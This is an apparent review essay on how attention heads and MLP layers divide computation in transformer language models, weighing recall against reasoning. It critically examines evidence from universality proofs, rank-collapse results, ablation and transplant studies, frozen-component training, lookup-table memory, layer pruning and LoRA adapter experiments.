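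*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that an attention head can exactly compute a plain neuron with the SiLU activation function. At each position, the head attends only to that position and to an extra "bias" token with a fixed vector.

Let z = r · x be the neuron's reading. The head gives its own position a score of 0 and a value of z, and the bias token a score of −z and a value of 0. For z = 2, softmax turns the scores 0 and −2 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The average value is

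0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76

which is SiLU(2). The head then multiplies this number by the neuron's writing vector. In this sense, a neuron is a very narrow attention head with no access to other positions.

Replacing an MLP layer with attention heads this way takes one head per neuron. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer and would need another 49,152 per layer, about 500 times as many, even though its MLP layers have only twice as many parameters as its attention layers. The construction also needs an unusual restriction on where heads may attend. Huben and Morris show how to build this restriction into the weights, but for GPT-2 that would mean adding a number in the billions to some attention scores, which would interfere with training.

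Gated neurons like Llama's are harder to reproduce with attention because their activation is the product of three factors: 1/(1 + e^−(g · x)), g · x, and u · x. A head of this kind can supply the first factor as an attention weight and either g · x or u · x as a value, but not both.

### Approximating any function

Other proofs build functions from attention without copying neurons one by one. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that two attention layers plus linear maps can approximate any continuous function of a sequence to any desired accuracy, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds.

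Their basic trick is to use attention for rounding. Suppose a head should output a number y between 0 and 1. The linear map adds extra positions with the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the head's scores fall with the squared distance between y and each value. The y² term in that distance is the same for every position, so it doesn't affect the softmax, and a dot product can supply the rest. For y = 0.37, with the squared distance multiplied by 1,000, the value 0.4 gets a score of −0.9 and 0.3 gets −4.9. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 0.398. Adding positions or heads makes the steps smaller, and with n positions and H heads, the error shrinks like 1/(nH).

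This is enough to imitate a ReLU that levels off at some maximum, and such pieces can be combined to build any continuous function. But the general construction divides the input space into a grid and uses several heads for each grid point. Two tokens of four numbers each, with ten grid points per number, require 10⁸ grid points and 4 × 10⁸ heads. The ReLU network in the same proof also needs neurons for every grid point, so the large number of units is not a weakness specific to attention.

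Hu and colleagues also trained small attention-only models to reproduce the outputs of a ReLU network, and adding heads reduced the error roughly as predicted. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the requirement to one attention layer with one head, again with linear layers attached.

These results show that, in principle, a transformer doesn't need MLP neurons for nonlinear computation. They don't favour attention over MLPs, though, because *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves a similar kind of universality for MLPs. Universality results also describe what a network can represent at unlimited size, which is weak evidence of what a network of realistic size learns.

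### Why pure attention collapses

A well-known result seems to suggest that attention can compute little on its own. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or skip connections. Skip connections create the residual stream by adding each layer's output to its input. Without them, each layer replaces the vectors it receives. In such a network, the vectors at all positions quickly become identical, so the matrix that contains them has rank one and the model can no longer distinguish its tokens.

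Let r measure how much the vectors at different positions differ. Each layer reduces it to at most

c · r³, where c = 4βH/√d

Here H is the number of heads, d is the length of the queries and keys, and β is a limit on the size of the weights. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, three layers reduce the difference to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. Attention outputs are averages, and averaging makes vectors more alike. This also makes the attention patterns at different positions more alike, so the next round of averaging removes even more of the difference.

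The proof guarantees collapse only if c is less than 1 and the vectors start out similar enough, but in experiments collapse also happened outside these conditions.

"Attention Is Not All You Need" found that skip connections are crucial to preventing collapse and MLPs are merely helpful, though its title might suggest that MLPs are what attention lacks. With skip connections, one path through the network bypasses every layer and carries the original tokens to the end, so there are always weights that avoid collapse. With MLPs but no skip connections, the same bound applies, except that c is larger by a factor that depends on how far the MLPs can stretch differences between their inputs. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues had skip connections and learned induction heads. Huben and Morris's construction also depends on skip connections, since its bias token would otherwise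 disappear after one layer.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) shows that, with suitable value matrices, layer normalisation can keep the vectors distinct, although Dong and colleagues had thought it made no difference. Letting each position attend to only a few others also slows the collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a preprint that gives conditions under which skip connections prevent collapse only if the weights are also large. Collapse would also hamper training because, as *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) explains, the gradients for the query weights vanish as the vectors become identical.

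Even with skip connections, signals that pass through many attention heads in a row fade quickly, so Dong and colleagues (2021) compare attention-only networks to a collection of shallow ones. If this is right, attention alone would be poorly suited to long chains of reasoning steps within one forward pass. MLP layers between the heads could restore the differences between tokens that averaging removes.

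### Word associations and context

What attention learns to do alongside an MLP may differ from what it can do in theory. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a noisy version of the induction task. A target token followed the trigger half of the time, and a fixed noise token followed it the other half. The target changed from sequence to sequence.

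The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. With the second MLP layer removed, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had learned the fixed association, and the attention head had learned to find the target and ignore positions with noise.

They attribute the division of labour between feed-forward layers and attention to learning speed. In a simplified model, they prove that a feed-forward layer gets a clear training signal about the noise token from few examples, while attention's value matrix needs more examples as the vocabulary grows. The feed-forward layer in this proof is linear, so the division does not depend on neurons being nonlinear. When a model has no MLP, its value matrix learns both the noise and the copying.

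The open model Pythia-1B behaves similarly. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, it learns to predict "the" within the first thousand training steps and starts to give the right name a higher probability than "the" after about two thousand. At step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the". When Chen and colleagues replaced some MLP matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only a matrix's strongest directions, the ratio rose to 12.3. For "Madrid is located in", the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30.

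On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect of this truncation depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the standard eight, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. If the MLP layers only interfered with reasoning, truncating them should have raised accuracy with both prompts.

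The study's conclusion also follows partly from its definitions. The study counts a prediction as an association if the prediction depends only on the last token, and as in-context reasoning if it depends on several tokens. In-context reasoning in this sense requires attention, because nothing else moves information between positions. Answering "Spain" counts as reasoning under this definition, although most other researchers would call it recall.

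### Which weights change when a model learns to reason

Developers often turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model by training it further on long worked solutions, so researchers can compare the two versions. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) found that attention's output matrices, which map the heads' results back into the residual stream, changed more than any other type of matrix in all but the smallest models. They propose that these matrices are the most important component for reasoning.

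They first tried transplants with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The base version solved 2 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the reasoning version solved 7. The base version with the reasoning version's output matrices solved 6. Transplanting the query, key and value matrices, or the MLP layers, reduced the score to 0, and the MLP transplant produced gibberish. But in larger models, transplanting the output matrices no longer improved the score notably. A transplant may also fail just because the new part doesn't match the old ones.

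They then trained only some parts of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 worked solutions. In every run, they also trained the normalisation constants and the token embedding and unembedding.

| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Token tables only | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Plus output matrices | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
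| Plus all of attention | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output matrices alone matched full training on the competition problems, but gave only a third of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. No run trained the MLP layers with attention frozen, so the crucial comparison is missing.

Even a perfect match would not show that attention does the reasoning, because the output matrices determine the input to the MLP layers, and changing them could make frozen neurons perform a computation they were already capable of. The experiment shows where a small change is enough to bring out reasoning.

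Shao and Wu also set different weight matrices to zero in layers 5 to 30 of the model. It still held a sensible conversation with the attention output matrices zeroed, but produced nonsense when any of the MLP matrices or the query matrices were zeroed. The query result is odd, because zeroing the output matrices removes everything that attention adds in those layers. With zero queries, all scores are equal, so every head outputs an equally weighted average of the earlier text. Wrong information can evidently do more damage than missing information, so the damage from an ablation is a poor measure of a component's importance.

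Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked instead for individual attention heads by tracing circuits for mathematics problems before and after reasoning training. Training on worked solutions added many heads to the circuits, and most of those heads stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and these joined and left the circuits as the reward changed.

To test whether the new heads mattered, researchers zeroed about five to ten of them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. In other models, which the researchers had trained themselves, ablating about ten new heads brought scores close to zero. A head's appearance in a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model needs it.

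The study can't show whether new neurons also appeared, because its circuits treat each attention head as a separate unit but each MLP layer as a single unit. All the MLP layers in the original circuits stayed active after training on a stronger model's solutions, but thousands of neurons inside them could have changed roles without the study detecting it.

### Heads and neurons that prefer recall or reasoning

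*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) compared attention heads and MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recording their activity at the last token on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. About 74% of the heads were consistently selective: 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning, and 125 of a mixed type. About a third of the neurons were also selective for one type of question.

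The neurons had to pass a much stricter statistical test and also show a large difference, so the two percentages are not comparable and are not evidence that heads specialise more than neurons.

The preferences are also correlations, so a head or neuron could show a preference for reasoning questions without doing any reasoning. One recall question was "What is the capital of France?" Its reasoning counterpart asked which continent Paris is in if it is the capital of France and France is in Europe. The reasoning question contains both "if" and the answer, so a head that responds to conditional sentences, or one that copies place names from the text, would show this preference. Other reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages such as Chickasaw, and a neuron that fires on foreign words would show it too.

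Fartale and colleagues used ablation to get causal evidence. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning, while disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. There were 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. They disabled layers, heads and neurons together, so the result doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs did the reasoning. The paper associates deeper layers with reasoning, but the three layers it lists as consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, and its recall layers go up to 25.

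### How each part changes the other's work

Attention mixes several earlier tokens into the vector that an MLP layer reads, so the MLP layer can change how much each of them counts. Suppose the mixture contains three parts of one token and one part of another. Neurons that respond only to the second token can add four more parts of it, so that it outweighs the first.

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured how much MLPs change each token's contribution in GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They split each vector into contributions from each token and ranked these by size before and after the MLP. The two rankings differed noticeably, with an average correlation of about 0.85 in GPT-2 and 0.79 in BERT. The MLPs often strengthened links between tokens that belong together,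 such as "soap" and "opera", but the surrounding residual connections and normalisation cancelled part of the effect. Even so, a researcher who looks only at attention patterns can misjudge which words a model has used.

MLP layers also affect where later heads attend, because those heads compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that includes the MLPs' output. An induction head that compares raw tokens can match "doctor" only with "doctor". If early neurons have added a direction for the medical profession to both "doctor" and "physician", the same head's attention scores can also match the two words by this shared meaning.

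The two parts are even harder to separate when a model writes out its reasoning. Within one forward pass, a result that appears in layer 30 of a 32-layer Llama model comes too late for layers 1 to 29. Those layers can't use it at later positions either, because an attention head in layer 10 reads only what the stream contained at layer 10. But if the model writes the result down as a token, every layer can use it at the positions that follow. Fifty written tokens give the model 50 × 32 = 1,600 layers in sequence instead of 32. One token out of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the model may need several tokens to pass on an intermediate result.

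Attention has to retrieve these results. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found heads in reasoning models that attend strongly to a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) worked out the whole process in small transformers that learned tasks such as parity, which asks whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1. At each step, a head fetches the last answer and the next bit from the list, and an MLP combines them. At the third step both are 1, so the MLP outputs 0.

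## Experiments that freeze, remove or enlarge one of the two parts

Transplants and ablations change a model that has already learned to rely on both attention and MLP layers. Researchers can instead restrict one part before training and see what the model can still learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) did this with small Llama-style transformers in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*

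### Training with one part frozen

They compared a standard model with three restricted ones:

- Frozen-MLP keeps the gate, up and down matrices of every MLP layer at their random starting values.
- Frozen-QK does the same with the query and key matrices. The attention patterns still depend on the text, and the rest of the model can learn to write vectors that these random matrices happen to match.
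- MixiT (Mixing Transformer) replaces every attention pattern with a random one that is the same for all texts. Its value matrices, MLP layers and token vectors train normally.

Two of the tasks require the model to follow references in the text. In retrieval, it sees up to 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and has to give the second. The k-hop task chains up to 16 induction-head steps. In "a d c a d a", one hop from the last a leads to the fifth symbol, d, because it follows the previous a. A second hop leads from that d to c, which follows the previous d.

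| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | – | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16 | – | 22 | 42 |
| Memorisation (bits per trainable parameter) | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

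MixiT failed at retrieval. The lists had 1 to 30 pairs, so picking a listed answer at random would be right about 13% of the time. MixiT was right 11% of the time. Its fixed patterns brought a random mixture of the list to the last position, so the neurons there received some information about many of the pairs, but they could not pick out the right one. This is evidence against the claim that MLP layers do the reasoning, at least where reasoning includes finding the relevant item in a text.

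A model with fixed attention patterns also added ten-digit numbers perfectly. Each digit always stands in the same place, so a fixed pattern can move it to where it is needed. Fixed patterns also make attention linear, which leaves the MLP layers to do nearly all the nonlinear computation, including the carrying. So neurons can supply the nonlinearity for arithmetic in a fixed format. Performance improved when more heads gave the neurons more mixtures of the tokens as input. On the brackets task, MixiT's accuracy rose from 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256.

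Frozen-MLP may still rely on its neurons for its perfect retrieval score. A random MLP turns the stream into thousands of nonlinear combinations, and the trained attention matrices in later layers can pick out the useful ones. The comparison with MixiT is therefore uneven, because MixiT removes attention's nonlinearity altogether while Frozen-MLP removes only the MLP's ability to learn. Neurons are probably unnecessary for retrieval, since attention-only models form induction heads, but this experiment can't show it. Dong and colleagues also report no Frozen-MLP results for addition or ordinary text, where freezing the MLPs would be most informative.

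The memorisation task tests storage. The model had to learn 512² random pairs, and each answer was one of 512 numbers, which takes 9 bits. That makes 2.36 million bits in all. Frozen-MLP learned 19% of the pairs with 394,880 trainable parameters, which gives

0.19 × 2,359,296 / 394,880 = 1.13

bits per parameter. (The paper's text attaches this figure to Frozen-QK and 2.25 to Frozen-MLP, but its table has them the right way round.) Freezing the MLP layers did the most damage, but attention also mattered. The query and key matrices had only 66,048 parameters, and freezing them cost the model 31% of the pairs. That is about 11 bits for each frozen parameter, far more than a parameter normally stores. Trained attention patterns must have helped the rest of the model to store more.

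### Models without MLP layers

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch without any MLP layers. The training texts were biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen attributes such as birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the attributes were random, they could calculate how many bits a model had learned. For example, learning a person's birth date from 67,200 possible dates counts as about 16 bits.

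When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Models without MLP layers stored about as much per parameter, which agrees with the theoretical result that attention's value and output matrices can serve as a memory. But removing the MLP layers lowers total capacity because it leaves fewer parameters. A model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small has about 88 million parameters in this set-up, enough for 176 million bits. Without its MLP layers, it would have about 31 million, enough for 62 million bits. If attention and MLP parameters store facts equally well, MLP layers hold most of the facts because they contain most of the parameters.

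With only 100 repetitions, models without MLP layers stored less than two thirds as much per parameter as full ones. Shrinking the MLP layers to a quarter of their size made almost no difference. MLP layers may therefore learn facts faster than attention does without having a higher final capacity. That could also explain some of the damage in the memorisation experiment by Dong and colleagues. Their models trained for 10,000 steps, so each pair came up at most about 40 times with the batch sizes they tried.

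Allen-Zhu and Li also trained mixtures of experts that used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Counting all parameters, these models stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than dense models. An expert can evidently store many facts even if it processes few of the tokens.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, built language models without MLP layers. They instead gave each attention layer a set of learned vectors that stayed the same for every text, in addition to the keys and values computed from the text. The models did as well as ordinary transformers on standard language-modelling tests.

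These networks have no separate MLP layers, but their persistent vectors are very similar to MLP neurons. A persistent key works like a neuron's reading vector and a persistent value like its writing vector. The main difference is that softmax replaces the activation function, so the weight on each persistent vector also depends on the scores of the other persistent vectors and the text positions. If a persistent key has a score of 2 and three text positions have a score of 0 each, its weight is e²/(e² + 3) = 0.71. With thirty such positions, it falls to 0.20. The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't need a separate layer with ReLU or SiLU neurons, but it gives little evidence about whether a transformer could do without a large store of fixed nonlinear units.

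Liu and Dai (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, removed attention instead. Their model, gMLP, mixes positions with learned weights that don't depend on the text, then multiplies the result by another part of the activations. In the same set-up as BERT, it predicted masked words as well as a transformer did. It was worse on some of the tasks they fine-tuned it for, until they made it substantially larger. MixiT did much worse on ordinary text, but its mixing weights were random rather than learned, so its results alone understate what fixed mixing can do. A model predicting masked words also sees context on both sides, which may make it less dependent on looking things up.

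### A lookup table in place of some experts

If much of the computation in MLP layers goes to recall, giving the model a way to recall things with less computation should free those layers for other work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested this with a module called Engram (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

Engram is a very large table of learned vectors. At each position, the module takes the last two and the last three tokens and converts each group into table addresses by a fixed formula. It joins the vectors it finds there into one vector e and adds a multiple of W_V e to the stream, where W_V is a learned matrix. The multiple is a gate between 0 and 1:

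α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here h is the current stream, W_K is another learned matrix, norm is RMSNorm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gate is needed because a phrase's meaning can depend on context and unrelated phrases sometimes share an address. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

One experiment compared a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters to a second model in which a 5.7-billion-parameter table replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer. Both models had the same total size, used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens of text.

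| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The lookup table improved reasoning scores more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table in effect makes the model deeper. An ordinary model needs several layers to work out what a name refers to. In one example they cite, a model represents "Diana, Princess of Wales" first as a country, then as a title, and only at layer 6 as a particular person. A table can supply much of this information at layer 2. When they compared the two models' internal vectors on names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the 30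 layers in the model without the table.

That explanation fits what happens with athletes' names in Pythia, where the early MLP layers identify the person. But similar vectors for names don't show that the later layers used the extra depth for reasoning. Some BBH tasks also require knowledge, and the scores are noisy. A version with an even larger table, of 18.5 billion parameters, scored higher still on BBH, at 57.5, but its score on a programming test fell from 40.8 to 38.4.

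However, the table can't replace the experts. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues tried different ways of splitting the parameters that are idle on a given token between the experts and the table. Prediction was best with 75–80% in the experts. With about 40%, the model was only as good as one without a table, and below that it got worse. Recall by lookup and computation by neurons are therefore partly separable, so it is misleading to treat the storage and reasoning claims as one.

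The researchers also switched the table off after training. The TriviaQA score fell to about 15 points, 29% of its previous value, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. They conclude that the table had become the model's main store of facts. But a model trained without a table scored 48.8 on TriviaQA. Training with the table raised the score by only 1.9 points, while switching it off afterwards lowered the score by 36. The experts could have stored most of those facts, but the table made that unnecessary during training.

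### Removing layers from trained models

The same problem affects experiments that remove attention or MLP layers from a finished model. They are easy to run, because the residual stream can simply bypass a layer. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked the layers of each type by how little they changed the stream:

score = 1 − cos(stream before the layer, stream after it)

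They then removed the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining the model. For Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers of each type, the average over eight benchmarks changed as follows:

| Layers removed | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| 16 | 73.8 | 65.9 |
| 32 | 73.8 | 55.7 |
| 48 | 66.9 | – |

Removing 32 attention layers barely lowered the score, while removing 32 MLP layers lowered it by 18 points. However, an MLP layer in this model has about 4.7 times as many parameters as an attention layer, so the comparison is not fair. Eight MLP layers hold 5.6 billion parameters, slightly more than 32 attention layers do, and removing them lowered the score by 1.4 points. At a similar number of parameters, removing attention layers still lowered the score less, but the difference was much smaller.

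Other groups got similar results. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered its average score by 0.9%. *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses only the query and key weights to choose which attention layers to remove, and suggests that some deep layers come to suppress their own output during training. Removing more layers can do much more damage, especially in smaller models. When He and colleagues removed 16 of the 32 attention layers from Llama 3 8B, its MMLU score fell from 65.5 to 38.2, where guessing would give 25.

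These results are useful for making models faster. They say much less about where a model computes, for several reasons.

A layer can change the stream very little and still determine the answer. Suppose an attention layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long. The cosine between the stream before and after the layer is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so the score is only 0.005. But that vector might mark the subject of a sentence as singular. The benchmarks would often not detect the loss of this information if the layer were removed, since most of them consist of short multiple-choice questions. A model that could no longer keep track of 30 pairs of symbols might do just as well on them.

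In a later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that attention layers also have low scores in models with random weights. They attribute this partly to the small size of attention outputs. Averaging tends to make vectors shorter. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.1. A score that is low even in an untrained model can't be a good measure of what a trained model has learned to compute.

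Layers can also compensate for each other, as neurons that share a fact do, so removing one can understate its role. Removing a layer can overstate its role too. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that removing the last layer of a model filled with facts can destroy far more than that layer's share of them. If removing any one of 12 layers destroyed half the facts, this test would imply that the layers together hold 600% of them.

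As in other zero ablations, some of the damage may come from giving the remaining layers unfamiliar input. Removing MLP layers also makes a model much worse at distinguishing tokens, according to He and colleagues. A model in that state would fail any task, whether or not the missing layers did the reasoning for it.

The individual benchmarks don't fit a simple division of labour either. With 16 MLP layers removed, Llama 2 70B scored 69.1 on MMLU, slightly above its original 68.5, even though MMLU relies heavily on knowledge. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt, fell from 83.8 to 53.6. If the removed layers had mainly stored facts, removing them should have hurt MMLU more than BoolQ.

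### When GPT-2's last MLP lowers the right answer's probability

An average over many texts can also hide cases where a layer makes predictions worse. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured how the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small changes the probability of the correct next token. The effect depended on seven neurons that all fire on most tokens. Balogh calls them consensus neurons because they tend to fire together when the text is predictable.

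| Consensus neurons firing | Tokens | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

At least five of the seven neurons fired on 89% of the tokens, and on those tokens the layer lowered the correct token's probability on average. Balogh suggests that a model could save computation and predict better by skipping the layer when all seven fire.

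But with all seven firing, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times. It made the model's top guess right more often while lowering the correct token's average probability. Training rewards a model for the logarithm of that probability, which can rise on average even when the average probability falls. Suppose the layer lowers one correct token from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises another from 0.01 to 0.02. The average probability falls by 0.02, as in the last row of the table. But the average loss improves by 0.32, because doubling a probability changes its logarithm much more than a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 does. Whether the layer does harm on predictable text therefore depends on the measure, and Balogh did not test how skipping it would affect perplexity.

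The study also shows that neurons can produce much of a layer's output but have little effect on how well the model predicts text. On the 11% of tokens where the model's predictions seemed least certain, five neurons produced 54% of the length of the layer's output, mostly by promoting common words such as "the" and "in". Zeroing these five neurons raised perplexity over the whole text by 0.2%. Zeroing ten other neurons, which produced 23% of the length, raised it by 1.3%.

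On whether this layer stores facts, Balogh found that the layer's own contribution put the correct answer among its top ten tokens for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. Zeroing the 20 neurons that a standard method identified as "knowledge neurons" raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions and that the facts come from attention through the residual stream. It is plausible that the neurons in this layer adjust predictions, but the results don't show that the facts come from attention. The residual stream also contains the output of eleven earlier MLP layers, and other studies found that facts are recalled mainly in the early and middle layers.

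### Adapters on one part

Fine-tuning offers another comparison. Developers often adapt a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are narrow matrices, and γ is a constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a width (rank) of 128, B and A together have about a million entries instead of 16.8 million. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices.

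Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA adapters work less well on attention than on the MLP layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters with 0.25 billion parameters learned less well than MLP adapters with 0.24 billion. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not help further. The pattern was the same in a mixture-of-experts model, on a small set of worked reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

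Shao and Wu's training experiment lacked this comparison. The two results are compatible, because training attention's output matrices may be enough to bring out reasoning even if training the MLP layers would have worked at least as well.

Having too few parameters can't explain why attention adapters did worse. In the mathematics runs, the model learned from about 320,000 attempts, and Thinking Machines estimates that each provides about one bit of information, since the only feedback is whether the answer was right. Even rank-1 adapters on all layers have 3 million parameters, and they learned as well as full fine-tuning.

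Thinking Machines tentatively attributes the advantage of MLP adapters to the size of the MLP layers. Early in fine-tuning, what a model learns from one example affects its other predictions through the gradients of all its weights, and the layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to this effect. Adapters on those layers therefore imitate full fine-tuning better. On this account, MLP adapters would outperform attention adapters even if attention did most of the reasoning.
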